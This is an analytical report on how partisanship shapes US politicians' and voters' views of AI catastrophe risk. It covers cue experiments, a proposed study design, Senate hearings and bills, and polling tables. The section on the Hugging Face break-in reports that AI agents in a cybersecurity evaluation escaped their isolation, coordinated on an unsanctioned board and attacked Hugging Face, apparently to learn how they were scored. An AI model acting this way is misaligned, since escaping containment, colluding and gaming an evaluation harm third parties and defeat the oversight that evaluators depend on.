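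This seems to conflict with the finding by Tappin, Berinsky and Rand that arguments persuade people equally well when their party leader disagrees. The results may differ because DiGiuseppe and Robison cast doubt on the argument's source, while the other experiment gave the leader's position without discrediting the source. If so, a scientist's warning about AI might remain just as persuasive after a Republican president dismisses it, but the same warning from a Democratic senator might persuade Republicans less once they know who is speaking. No one has tested this with warnings of AI catastrophe, and neither example covers a warning from a chatbot.

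Polls that mention parties are less informative, because the wording usually changes along with the party. The advocacy group Demand Progress surveyed 2,257 likely voters in November 2025 about a proposal to stop states from passing their own AI laws (*National AI Toplines*, 2025). When the question named no sponsor, 57% of Democrats and 47% of Republicans said states should be allowed to pass such laws, a gap of 10 points. A later question said that Republicans wanted to put the ban on state laws into the annual military funding bill and that Democrats opposed this. On that question, 65% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans sided with the Democratic argument, a gap of 33 points.

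The party labels may not explain the extra 23 points, because the second question also mentioned the military bill and gave an argument from each side, including one about national security. Either change could have moved Republicans without any party label. Five other questions named Donald Trump as a sponsor of the ban, but Demand Progress put them only to Democrats. Two were about what Democratic leaders should do, and three were about how people would react if Democratic politicians supported the ban, so none of them can show whether Trump's name changed anyone's opinion of the policy.

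Demand Progress' press release *As Democratic Leader Jeffries Keeps Quiet* misleadingly said that 79% of independent voters wanted Democratic leaders to oppose the ban, although the pollsters had asked only people who called themselves Democrats.

### Company leaders and the Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation. The evaluation group METR (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot".

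The Hugging Face break-in came to light while the research company Engagious was testing messages about AI risk. Its *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) describes focus groups of conservative and liberal men and women, who used dials to register their reactions as they listened. In the first round, in late July, participants heard that people should worry about catastrophe because Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei, who run leading AI companies, had warned of it. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not. For the second round, in August, Engagious replaced the three men's warnings with an account of the break-in. Both conservatives and liberals then found catastrophe much more plausible. Most of them had not heard of the break-in before.

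The company leaders' warnings divided people by ideology, although none of the three men was speaking for a party. A warning may therefore become associated with politics even when no politician is involved. Because the script named all three together, it is unclear whether conservatives distrusted one of them in particular or anyone who warns about a product while selling it.

The break-in may have persuaded more widely because it let people judge an event for themselves rather than take someone's word for it. But Engagious also changed other parts of the script. The second version acknowledged that AI risk sounds like science fiction, and it replaced a weak argument that AI makes people dumber with a stronger one that it is dehumanizing. The company's summary doesn't give the number of participants, and the company did not randomly assign people to the scripts. The comparison is a good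 reason to run an experiment on real incidents, but it is weak evidence of how much the break-in itself changed anyone's mind.

The focus groups also supported specific rules, such as government testing and an emergency "kill switch", whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Politicians who want such rules may therefore not need to convince voters that AI could kill them. Conservatives were warier of "more regulation" in general than of these measures. Some conservative men feared that China would not restrain itself if the United States did, and most of them favored a binding international agreement.

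### The missing experiment

A direct test would randomly assign participants to six groups. Five would read the same short warning, for example that AI companies may soon build systems that nobody can control and that these could kill most people on Earth. The first four groups would see it attributed to a Republican senator, a Democratic senator, both senators together or nobody in particular. The fifth would see it attributed to one senator and followed by a rebuttal from the opposing party's leader. The sixth would read no warning.

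| Groups compared, among Republican voters | What the difference measures |
|---|---|
| Unattributed warning and no warning | The information effect |
| Democrat's warning and unattributed warning | The out-party cue effect |
| Democrat's warning and no warning | Whether there is a net backlash |
| Joint warning and Republican's warning | What adding a Democrat does to a Republican's message |
| Democrat's warning with and without a Republican leader's rebuttal | How much of the effect a party leader can undo |

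Making the same comparisons among Democrats would require reversing the parties and either splitting the rebuttal group in two or adding another. The joint warning is the most relevant to cross-party endorsement. If it raises concern equally in both parties while each senator's separate warning opens a partisan gap, endorsement by both parties has an effect beyond that of adding a second speaker.

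The warning must come from real senators, or the researchers would be deceiving participants about politicians' views. They could use a statement signed by both a Republican and a Democrat, which they could truthfully attribute to either or both. Another possible model is *Is it the Message or the Messenger?* (Afrouzi, Arteaga and Weisburst, 2023), which compared immigration speeches by Presidents Obama and Trump with identical speeches read by an actor. Describing the speaker only as "a Republican senator" would isolate the effect of party, whereas naming a famous senator would also bring in people's feelings about that person.

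Participants would rate the danger from 0 to 100 and answer separate questions about regulation, trust and how much AI matters to their vote. The main result would be how much a Democratic senator's name changes concern among Democrats, minus how much it changes concern among Republicans. The sample has to be large because this calculation combines four averages, one for each party and version of the warning, and each average adds some random error.

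If σ is the standard deviation of the answers and n is the number of people in each cell, the standard error of the result is

√(4σ²/n) = 2σ/√n.

For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference with the usual 5% significance test, the difference must be about 2.8 times the standard error. Suppose σ is 28, roughly what it would be if answers were spread evenly over the whole scale, and the researchers want to detect a difference of 5 points between the parties' responses. Then

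5 = 2.8 × 2 × 28/√n,

so √n is about 31.4 and n is about 980. The four cells need some 3,900 people. All six groups, each with Democrats and Republicans, make 12 cells and need about 11,800, only slightly more than Battiston and colleagues surveyed.

Smaller studies would miss most plausible effects. Wang (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Political Polarization*, registered a trial of 600 to 800 people to test whether thinking about one's economic or cultural identity changes responses to AI. Wang calculated, and the formula above confirms, that the smallest difference the trial could detect between the two identity groups is 0.49 to 0.56 standard deviations. That would be 14 to 16 points on the 100-point scale, more than twice the largest effect of the catastrophe headlines.

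Even 980 people per cell might be too few. If an unattributed warning raised concern by 6 points, about as much as the headlines did, and an opposing party's label reduced that effect by 28%, as it did for ChatGPT, Republicans would respond about 1.7 points less to a Democrat's warning than to an unattributed one. If Democrats responded equally to both, detecting this difference between the parties would take about 8,500 people per cell. A study with 980 per cell that found no significant difference would rule out a large cue effect but not one of this size.

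Asking people about the danger before they read anything would reduce the sample needed. If their first and second answers have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first answer cuts the sample roughly in half, to 500 people per cell and 6,000 in total. But people may stick to an answer they have just given, which would make the warning's effect look smaller than it is.

The researchers would also have to survey the same people again some weeks later, since an effect that disappears by then matters little politically. If the 5-point difference had shrunk to 2.5 points, they would need four times as many people to detect it. Some participants would also drop out before the second survey. It would be cheaper to follow up only the groups that read the joint warning, the Democrat's warning and no warning, and to assign more people to each from the start.

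## What American politicians have said and done about AI risk

Outside experiments, where researchers choose the warning, voters can respond only to what politicians actually say. Since 2023, senators from both parties have held hearings and written bills on AI together, but they have usually talked about jobs, children, privacy or China, and much less often about catastrophe. President Trump has told Republicans that the most serious warnings are exaggerated.

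### The hearings and forums of 2023

Josh Hawley, the senior Republican on a Senate judiciary subcommittee, and Richard Blumenthal, its Democratic chair, led the Senate's best-known early hearings on AI. The first took place in May 2023, less than six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT. In the transcript, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of A.I* (2024), Hawley asks whether AI will turn out like the printing press, which spread knowledge and liberty, or like the atom bomb, whose consequences "continue to haunt us to this day". He did not think anyone in the room knew the answer.

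Blumenthal was more worried about jobs. He read out an old remark in which OpenAI's Sam Altman, who was there to testify, had called superhuman machine intelligence "probably the greatest threat to the continued existence of humanity". Blumenthal suggested that Altman might have meant the effect on jobs, and Altman replied mainly about jobs. Viewers therefore heard an explicit warning of extinction followed almost at once by a discussion of employment. Another witness, the psychologist Gary Marcus, then pointed out that Altman had not said what his worst fear was.

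By July, Blumenthal was speaking directly about extinction. At a hearing that month, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's transcript, Blumenthal described the public's fear of "an intelligence device out of control, autonomous, self-replicating". He said the witnesses' testimony reinforced such fears and pointed to "potentially even human extinction". He wanted a new agency that would write rules and also develop countermeasures in case someone built an AI system that resisted attempts to turn it off.

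Hawley spoke next and listed his priorities as "workers; kids; consumers; and national security". To him, the true nightmare was a world in which two or three corporations controlled AI and acted like governments. The two senators agreed that Congress should act, but the Democrat warned about extinction and the Republican about corporate power. Amy Klobuchar, another Democrat, praised their cooperation but feared that without quick action Congress "could decay into not just partisanship but inaction".

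In September 2023 Senator Richard Blumenthal's office published his and Hawley's joint framework for an AI law. It proposed that an independent body license companies that develop the most advanced models. It also proposed letting people sue AI companies for harm, restricting exports to China and Russia, and limiting the use of generative AI with children. It did not mention extinction or loss of control, although its licensing rules would have covered the systems most likely to cause them.

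Chuck Schumer, then the Democratic majority leader, worked with the Democrat Martin Heinrich and the Republicans Todd Young and Mike Rounds to invite more than 150 experts to nine private forums on AI. The eighth, in December 2023, dealt with long-term risks and "doomsday scenarios". In the *Senator Schumer Opening Statement* (2023), he asked whether AI could help someone create a deadly pathogen or could surpass the smartest humans. But he wanted to discuss such risks "in concrete and sober terms", and described AI as less inherently dangerous in most uses than nuclear power or bioengineering.

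The participants disagreed about how serious the threat was, according to the Washington Examiner's *'Doomsday' artificial intelligence*. Young told reporters afterwards that there were many gradations between a doomsday risk and none. The four senators published a 30-page roadmap for legislation in May 2024. Michigan Public (2024) reported that one of the roadmap's many aims was to mitigate "potential long-term risk scenarios", a phrase few voters would recognize as referring to human survival. Frazier (2024), in *The Road to Regulating AI*, notes that critics found the roadmap short on detail and too focused on innovation.

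### Two proposals about extreme risks

The clearest cross-party warning about mass harm from AI came in April 2024, from the Republican senators Mitt Romney and Jerry Moran, the Democrat Jack Reed, and Angus King, an independent who caucuses with the Democrats. *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, published by Reed's office, describes their plan as the first in Congress to deal only with the extreme risks of advanced AI. In the announcement, Romney warned of "enormous risks to national security and our humanity at large", Reed of "catastrophic challenges", Moran of extreme risks to national security, and King of bad actors who might misuse AI to cause harm.

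The framework from Senators Romney, Reed, Moran and King covered people who use AI to make biological, chemical, nuclear or cyber weapons. An attack with such weapons could kill on the scale of an AI catastrophe. The senators left out the possibility that an AI system might escape human control, and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that warns of extinction from AI, asked them to add this risk. MIRI's *Response to Romney, Reed, Moran, King Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024) argues that systems people cannot control could be catastrophic even when their users mean well.

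Romney was a Republican, but he was a weak messenger to many in his party because he had voted to convict Trump in both impeachment trials. He left the Senate in January 2025.

Hawley and Blumenthal did address loss of control in a bill they introduced in September 2025. Under the U.S. Senate's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025), developers would have to submit their most advanced systems to the Department of Energy for testing or pay at least $1 million for each day they failed to comply. The rule would apply to models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, according to Nextgov's *Senators propose federal approval framework for advanced AI systems going to market* (2025). The department would help Congress judge whether AI could "pose existential threats to humanity" and, if superintelligence seemed likely, would draw up options for controlling it, including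 nationalization.

The senators used much milder language in public. Axios' *Hawley and Blumenthal unveil AI evaluation bill* (2025) quotes Hawley as saying that Congress must not let "national security, civil liberties, and labor protections" take second place to AI. Blumenthal mentioned threats to infrastructure, labor markets and civil liberties. A memo that Axios saw did refer to loss of control, but voters rarely read bills or memos, so most of those who heard about the proposal would have heard about jobs and liberties. Hawley and Blumenthal were the bill's only sponsors when they introduced it, according to the U.S. Senate's official record.

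### Trump's words and his administration's actions

In October 2023, President Joe Biden ordered developers of the most powerful AI models to share the results of safety tests with the government. Donald Trump revoked the order on the first day of his second term, in January 2025. A few weeks later, Vice President JD Vance told an international summit in Paris that he had come to talk about AI opportunity, not AI safety.

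That spring, House Republicans added a ten-year block on most state AI laws to Trump's main tax and spending bill. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it in July 2025. By then so many people had condemned the proposal that Senate Republicans almost seemed to have no choice, according to the Washington news outlet NOTUS. The vote is weak evidence of how dangerous senators thought AI was. Marsha Blackburn, the Tennessee Republican who led the effort to remove the block, wanted to protect children and musicians, and others objected to the federal government overruling the states.

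Trump tried again in December 2025 with an executive order meant to curb state AI laws. In it, he asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard", NOTUS reported. The White House sent Congress an outline of such a law in March 2026. A few months later, Trump issued another order that added some oversight of AI companies, although he still generally opposed strict regulation.

Trump made his clearest statements about catastrophe in September 2026, after Sam Altman, Elon Musk and Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for slower AI development. Two days later he told reporters that whoever wins with AI wins (Stanciuc, *Trump rejects AI slowdown days after CEOs called for it*, 2026). He called the dire warnings exaggerated and blamed "negative forces" for claims about things that would not happen (NPR, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*, 2026). He also said that all the country needed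 was a "SMART PRESIDENT" (CBS News, *Trump dismisses push for AI regulation despite warnings from tech leaders*, 2026).

*Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown* (Garekar, 2026) describes Trump as seeing AI mainly as a contest between the United States and China. But in these remarks he also dismissed the danger itself, so Republican voters heard their party's most prominent politician tell them not to worry.

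The administration's actions have been stricter than Trump's words. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) says that the administration in effect already approves advanced models before companies release them. A White House body called the SI Force has also given leading developers until the end of December 2026 to hire outside safety auditors. A voter who hears only Trump's remarks would conclude that the government doesn't take the danger seriously, though one who follows policy closely might conclude that it does.

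### Dissent among Republicans and on the left

Hawley has remained the most prominent Republican critic of AI in Congress, and once said that "Americanism and the transhumanist revolution cannot coexist". Ron DeSantis, the Republican governor of Florida, has opposed federal attempts to override state AI laws and proposed an AI bill of rights. Florida had already passed laws on AI in political advertisements and in child sexual abuse material, but these laws do not address catastrophe.

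Other Republicans objected to Trump's December 2025 order for similar reasons. Representative Byron Donalds of Florida opposed a blanket ban on state laws over privacy and safety concerns. Clay Higgins of Louisiana wanted states to try out different rules. Mike Lawler of New York favored a federal framework but didn't want to shut the states out. In a memo to party leaders, the Republican strategist Chapin Fay warned against siding with "a historically unpopular tech industry". Republicans had several reasons to depart from Trump's position that didn't involve human survival.

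The White House's March 2026 outline exposed more disagreements among Republicans over children's safety online, copyright and the data centers that run AI systems, according to Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift*. Hawley wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, while others preferred transparency rules and parental controls.

On the left, Bernie Sanders, an independent who sits with the Democrats, has come closer to warning of catastrophe. He said the fear of AI running the world was "not quite so outrageous" as people may have thought. But he has also said that AI is not inherently bad and that what matters is who controls it and why. Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez proposed a halt to AI data center construction, an idea that Democratic senator Mark Warner called "idiocy". Voters who hear about the proposal may connect AI danger with a broader left-wing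 campaign against wealthy technology companies.

Several House Democrats have talked about extinction more directly. Don Beyer of Virginia argued that Congress could not ignore even a one-in-a-thousand chance that humanity would end. Brad Sherman of California recalled what happened to the Neanderthals when a more intelligent species arrived. Among Republicans, Mike Rounds has warned that criminals could use AI to create pandemics, but Nancy Mace of South Carolina said other risks would "seem tame by comparison" if the United States fell behind China.

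### The bills before Congress in December 2026

Senators from both parties seemed close to a joint AI safety bill in September 2026. Gold (2026) reported on 10 September, in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, that they might introduce it the following week. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the draft would have given AI companies a legal duty of care and let the government block unsafe models, but also overridden state AI laws. By early December, Hashim and colleagues counted three serious bills on advanced AI, and only a House draft had support from both parties.

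| Bill | Leading backers | Main proposal |
|---|---|---|
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer (Democrats), Celeste Maloy (Republican) | Government evaluators inside AI companies, with power to limit how fast capabilities grow |
| MONITOR Act | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Government approval before a company releases an advanced model |
| FRONTIER Act | Lori Trahan (Democrat) | An evaluation system without binding federal safety standards |

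All three bills would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, let the government block dangerous models and leave stronger state laws in place. The SAFE AI Act, the strictest of the three, would make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm other people, and could in effect stop companies from fully automating AI research. Most of its measures would take effect only after 18 months.

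Representatives Jacobs, Maloy and Beyer made different cases for their AI safety bill in November. *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, 2026) quotes Jacobs as saying that companies' models had broken out of test environments and hacked other companies, as in the Hugging Face break-in. Beyer cited recent incidents and a growing number of expert warnings. Maloy said that companies should show they had done their homework, and that the bill would give them clear rules and leave room for Utah, Maloy's state, to set its own. A Republican voter who heard only Maloy would hear a Republican support AI testing, but not express worry about catastrophe.

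The FRONTIER Act shows how hard it is to keep both parties on a bill. In June 2026, Trahan and the California Republican Jay Obernolte released a joint draft that would have overridden state AI laws for three years. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. Trahan's revised bill no longer overrides stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it, though the two are still talking. Overriding state laws appeals to Republicans who want light regulation but puts off many Democrats and some Republicans, including those who opposed Trump's order.

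Some Republicans want their party to respond to public concern. Representative Nathaniel Moran of Texas has argued that Republicans should offer safeguards that still let the United States move quickly. Both parties attacked Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, at hearings in December over AI chips that allegedly reached China. The parties can therefore unite against an AI company without agreeing that AI could cause a catastrophe.

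### Two counts of Congress

Individual quotations cannot show what most members think. Two attempts to review the whole of Congress in 2026 reached different conclusions.

In January, an independent analyst had the AI model Claude Sonnet 4.5 search the web for every member's public statements. A second model, GPT-4o, then scored each member on how seriously they took artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people at nearly all intellectual tasks), how worried they were about a risk to humanity, and how much they focused on competition with China. The analyst compared the scores with a measure of ideology.

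Taking advanced AI seriously had no obvious connection with ideology. Scores for worry about humanity also looked mostly random, but most of the highest-scoring members were Democrats. The most conservative members were more likely than the most progressive to focus only on China.

The analyst's list of members of Congress who took advanced AI seriously contains ten Democrats, ten Republicans and Sanders, and its descriptions of them show where the parties differ.

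| On the list | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Take advanced AI seriously | 10 | 10 |
| Of these, at least somewhat worried about its safety | 9 | 4 |

The four Republicans are Hawley, Rounds, Nathaniel Moran and Dan Crenshaw. The analyst was unsure about Crenshaw, whose entry is based on a 2023 podcast. With so few people, one or two doubtful cases would noticeably change the comparison.

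NOTUS published its count of congressional views on AI in June. Its journalist Anusha Mathur collected statements and bills from 256 members of Congress, including 134 Democrats and 118 Republicans, and classified each member as generally critical of AI, generally positive or mixed. Mathur then emailed every member of Congress to ask whether their label was right. Ten gave interviews, 38 sent statements, and Mathur changed some labels as a result. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were classified as positive, and nearly 60% of the Democrats as critical. Fewer than 15% of the Republicans were classified as critical, and fewer than 15% of the Democrats as positive.

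The two counts differ mainly because they measured different things. For example, a Republican who expects AI to surpass humans and wants the United States to build it first takes advanced AI seriously, but NOTUS would probably count that view as positive. It would count a Democrat who wants rules to protect privacy as critical, even if that Democrat had never mentioned superintelligence. NOTUS's categories were broad enough that it treated Democratic senator Ron Wyden's remarks about privacy as evidence of a critical view, and Republican senator Mike Lee's call for easier permits for AI infrastructure as evidence of a positive one. Neither remark shows whether the senator thinks AI could cause mass death.

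Both counts involve a lot of judgment. The January analyst found no substantial statements by 151 members, more than a quarter of Congress, and said the model's scores were noisy but seemed reasonable in spot checks. A model applies the same instructions to everyone, but it can score a member only on what its search finds, which may be just a few old remarks.

Mathur's reading of the statements was more careful, but politicians could influence the result. The first version of the NOTUS count had a dozen more Democrats in the critical group. After the emails went out, anxious staff members called to say that "critical" was too simple. Representative Dave Min of California, who had said that AI's effects might lead to "a revolution", sent a more balanced statement and moved to the mixed group. Without the changes, the critical share of Democrats would have been about 9 percentage points higher,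 close to 70%. Only one Republican asked to change category, from mixed to very positive.

These complaints show that many Democratic politicians did not want voters to see them as opponents of AI. Darrell West, a researcher at the Brookings Institution, pointed to the money that AI companies were spending on the 2026 elections, and some Democrats worried about falling behind China. Republicans seemed more comfortable with their position. Tom McClintock of California wrote that the less government was involved, the better. Even so, none of the Republicans who spoke to Mathur opposed all regulation.

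The NOTUS count is good evidence that the parties in Congress differ over how to treat AI companies, but weak evidence that they differ over the risk of AI catastrophe. The January count addresses that risk more directly and suggests a smaller difference, concentrated among a few outspoken members.

### What kept early AI laws bipartisan

Democratic and Republican state legislators have similar concerns about AI but disagree about how to regulate it. In Jacobson and colleagues' survey of state legislators, 76% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern. The parties also did not differ significantly on whether to start regulating now. But 67% of Democrats favored formal government regulation over looser oversight, compared with 38% of Republicans. They also disagreed about particular uses, such as police work, where 51% of Democrats and 18% of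 Republicans thought AI's risks outweighed its benefits.

Idaho lawmakers avoided a party fight over software that helps judges decide which defendants to release before trial. In 2019 a Republican proposed a bill requiring proof that the software was free of racial bias. When opponents denied that there was any such bias, supporters began to stress transparency, and the legislature unanimously passed a version that only opened the software to public inspection. Bail insurers, whose business the software threatened, also helped the bill and gave Republicans a reason to regulate the software.

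In 2019, Illinois passed a law with bipartisan support that required employers to tell job applicants when AI would review their video interviews and to get their consent. Two years later, a small group of Republicans voted against an amendment that required some employers to report applicants' race, even though it had no enforcement provisions. Jacobson and colleagues suspect that the earlier agreement was partly a "pseudo-consensus". Democrats may have supported weak rules as a first step, while Republicans may have supported them to avoid stronger ones.

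Colorado's experience suggests that agreement can also return. In 2021, the legislature divided along party lines over a law on discrimination by AI in insurance, which civil rights and consumer groups supported and insurers and business groups opposed. The next year, six academics supported a law limiting facial recognition in schools and policing, and industry opposition was weak. Some Republicans who had fought the insurance law voted for this one. Jacobson and colleagues call the tactic behind such successes "subsystem shopping", which means placing a new issue in whichever policy field has the least party conflict.

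Jacobson and colleagues say this early cooperation ended because AI became linked to subjects that already divided the parties, rules became stricter and more specific, and lobbying became better organized. Their cases support this account fairly well, except for the point about lobbying. But they studied only four laws, all passed by 2022, so they did not directly observe what happened after ChatGPT made AI a national issue.

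Lawmakers in the study cooperated best on new problems, so they might cooperate on the risk of a machine escaping human control, which is new and not tied to either party. But the usual remedies are licensing, government testing and the power to block models, and Republicans tended to resist such strong measures. An AI bill could therefore lose Republican votes even if its supporters persuaded most Republicans that the danger was real.

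### Whether the cross-party senators delayed division

Democrats and Republicans cooperated more when Hawley, Blumenthal, Schumer and their colleagues were holding hearings and forums. In 2024 House leaders of both parties appointed 12 Democrats and 12 Republicans to an AI task force, and all 24 backed its 85 recommendations. Representative Seth Magaziner, a Rhode Island Democrat, told NOTUS that much of this cooperation had since "ground to a halt", and blamed Trump's hands-off approach. Republicans whom NOTUS interviewed also described a split. Vince Fong of California called Trump's leadership crucial, and Troy Downing of Montana said Democrats wanted heavier regulation.

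This timing fits the idea that cross-party endorsement delays division, but only if the endorsement has to come from party leaders. Hawley and Blumenthal kept working together after Trump returned to office, but the parties in Congress still moved apart. Cooperation between a few senators from each party was evidently not enough to stop that once a president took a clear side.

There is also good reason to doubt that the senators caused the earlier agreement. State legislators of both parties were passing AI laws together in 2019, four years before the first Hawley and Blumenthal hearing. Partisan cues were still scarce, and most proposals would have required little of companies. These conditions made it easier for senators to cooperate, and could have kept the parties in agreement for a while even without Senate hearings.

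The 99–1 vote is the best evidence that dissent inside the Republican Party made a difference, since it stopped a proposal that House Republicans had already passed. But Hawley was one of many opponents, and most had reasons unrelated to catastrophe. The case for crediting the cross-party senators would be stronger if Republicans who worked closely with them had moved less towards Trump's position than similar Republicans who had not worked closely with them. Neither count of Congress includes that comparison, and neither covers both 2023 and 2026 using the same method.

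The evidence so far suggests that cross-party cooperation mostly lasted while other conditions kept politicians together, and did little to hold them together when those conditions changed. It may still have left some room for later agreement. Maloy can support strict testing in 2026 without being the first Republican to do so, because Hawley proposed it in 2023. Democrats will take control of Congress in January 2027, and a vote on the SAFE AI Act would show how many other Republicans are willing to join them.

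## How Republican and Democratic voters' views of AI have changed

By 2026 Democrats and Republicans in Congress increasingly disagreed about how to treat AI companies. Their voters' views had diverged too, though more over whom to trust with AI than over whether it is dangerous. Each gap in the tables is the Democratic figure minus the Republican one, so a positive gap means Democrats are more likely to hold the view.

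### General concern

At first, Republicans were more worried about AI than Democrats. Anderson and Bishop compare several years of answers to Pew Research Center's question on whether AI in daily life makes people "more concerned than excited". In 2021, 37% of all adults said it did, which implies about 43% of Republicans if the parties had equal numbers of supporters.

| Survey | Democrats | Republicans | Gap |
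|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 31% | about 43% | about −12 |
| 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 |
| June 2025 (5,023 adults) | 51% | 50% | +1 |

Between 2021 and 2023, as ChatGPT brought AI to most people's attention, concern about it rose by about 15 points in both parties. Over the next two years, concern rose 5 points among Democrats and fell 9 points among Republicans, which closed the gap between the parties.

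Republicans used to be more concerned about AI than Democrats, and which party did more to close that gap depends on the starting year. Since 2021, Democrats' concern has risen by 20 points and Republicans' by about 7. But if we start from 2023, a drop in Republicans' concern accounts for 9 of the 14 points by which the gap closed.

Democrats and Republicans were equally concerned about AI in June 2025, but Democrats' concern was rising while Republicans' was falling. If both trends had continued at the same pace, Democrats would have been about 8 points more concerned than Republicans a year later. Surveys by the University of Pennsylvania's Annenberg Public Policy Center, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), found gaps close to that size. In February and March, 45% of Democrats and 38% of Republicans expected AI's impact on the United States over the next ten years to be negative.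 In June and July, 41% of Democrats and 36% of Republicans did.

Republican and Democratic voters differ more when asked whether they like AI. In April 2026, Fox News found that 53% of Republicans had a favorable opinion of AI, while 61% of Democrats had an unfavorable one. In a poll of voters about seven weeks earlier, which The Greek Courier (2026) reposted, 33% of Republicans were positive and 33% negative, compared with 20% and 56% of Democrats. These answers may partly reflect people's views of AI companies or the president.

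Even so, a person's politics is a poor guide to how worried they are about AI. A Clearer Thinking study of 16 concerns about AI found that political alignment had no significant effect on overall concern. All the characteristics in its statistical model together explained only 8% of the variation between people.

### Catastrophe and the pace of development

Liberals and conservatives have moved apart in their fear that AI will cause human extinction, mostly because liberals grew more worried. In April 2023, 46% of the 20,810 adults who answered YouGov's *How concerned, if at all, are you about the possibility that AI* (2023) were very or somewhat concerned that AI would end the human race. Conservatives were then 3 points more likely than liberals to be worried. By September 2026, according to YouGov, liberals were 17 points more likely than conservatives to be worried. Concern had risen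 19 points among liberals and fallen 1 point among conservatives.

Conservatives' concern about AI stayed at about 45% through three years of warnings from politicians, scientists and company leaders, with no sizable net backlash or increase in worry. Gaps by ideology tend to be wider than gaps by party because both parties contain moderates.

In a September 2026 poll for Politico, voters were less divided over whether catastrophe is possible. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard, 2026) reports that 63% of respondents saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026) reports that 70% of Kamala Harris's 2024 voters and 60% of Donald Trump's saw at least a "moderate" chance. The two groups were equally likely to be "almost certain" that AI could wipe out humanity, as 17% of all adults were.

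Most Trump voters therefore took seriously a danger that Trump has called exaggerated. But Politico published the results within days of his clearest remarks, so many respondents had probably answered before hearing them.

Most Americans also fear that AI models will act on their own to harm people, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). But when a Quinnipiac University poll asked which concerned people more, 52% chose humans using AI to harm humanity and 33% chose autonomous AI agents doing so.

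Two polls on the speed of AI development allow a before-and-after comparison for the autumn of 2026, although different pollsters ran them. At the start of June, YouGov (2026) found that majorities of both parties thought AI was advancing too quickly. In September, the Associated Press and the research organization NORC asked a similar question. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports that 27% of adults thought the speed was about right and 8% thought it was too slow.

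| Question | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Concerned that "AI will cause the end of the human race on Earth" | 2023 | 42% (liberals) | 45% (conservatives) | −3 | YouGov |
| The same | September 2026 | 61% (liberals) | 44% (conservatives) | +17 | YouGov |
| Concerned that "a technology" will do so | March 2026 | 46% | 37% | +9 | YouGov |
| At least a "moderate" chance that advanced AI could destroy humanity | September 2026, over 2,000 adults | 70% (Harris voters) | 60% (Trump voters) | +10 | Landymore |
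| AI is advancing too quickly | 29 May to 1 June 2026 | 71% | 66% | +5 | YouGov |
| AI is developing "too fast" | September 2026, 2,140 adults | 76% | 54% | +22 | Labow |
| AI's risks are "very serious" | 18 to 21 September 2026 | 53% | 29% | +24 | YouGov |

The gap between Democrats and Republicans on whether AI is moving too fast was 17 points wider in September than in June, mostly because fewer Republicans said it was. This would fit a response to Trump, who rejected calls for a slowdown in mid-September. But some of the Republican drop may come from the change of pollster, since pollsters recruit people differently. The national figures suggest that this mattered. In May, 71% of the adults YouGov interviewed said AI was moving too fast, against 64% in the September poll, even though the summer had brought alarming news.

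### Staying ahead of China

Republicans and Democrats differ most clearly over what they would give up for safety. In June 2026, Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) asked 3,488 adults how important it was for the United States to lead the world in developing AI. Among Republicans, 54% called it extremely or very important, compared with 34% of Democrats. The gap by age was larger, with 56% of people aged 65 and over giving those answers, compared with 26% of people under 30.

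In the Politico poll, 58% of Harris voters and 44% of Trump voters agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify pausing its development, according to Landymore. Some 28% of Harris voters and 40% of Trump voters wanted companies to keep building powerful AI for its potential benefits. Since 60% of Trump voters saw at least a moderate chance that AI could destroy humanity, at least 16% of Trump voters saw that danger but did not back a pause. Goddard reports that Trump's voters were especially likely to prioritize staying ahead of other countries, including China.

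In a Fox News poll, 8 in 10 voters said they would rather develop AI carefully than develop it rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to choose speed, but most Republicans still chose care. A politician who warns of AI catastrophe and proposes safety tests is therefore asking Republicans for something most of them already want, but proposing a pause will lose some who believe the warning.

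### Trust, regulation and reputation

Voters' trust in the government and companies to handle AI has changed far more than their concern about it. In 2024, Republicans were more skeptical than Democrats of the government's ability to regulate AI. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* (2026) shows that by February 2026, Democrats were more skeptical. The parties also swapped places on whether companies would behave responsibly, but that shift was smaller.

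| Question | Date and sample | Democrats | Republicans | Gap | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Little or no confidence in the US government "to regulate use of AI effectively" | 2024 | 54% | 70% | −16 | Pew Research Center |
| The same | February 2026 | 74% | 61% | +13 | Pew Research Center |
| Little or no confidence in US companies "to develop and use AI responsibly" | 2024 | 59% | 60% | −1 | Pew Research Center |
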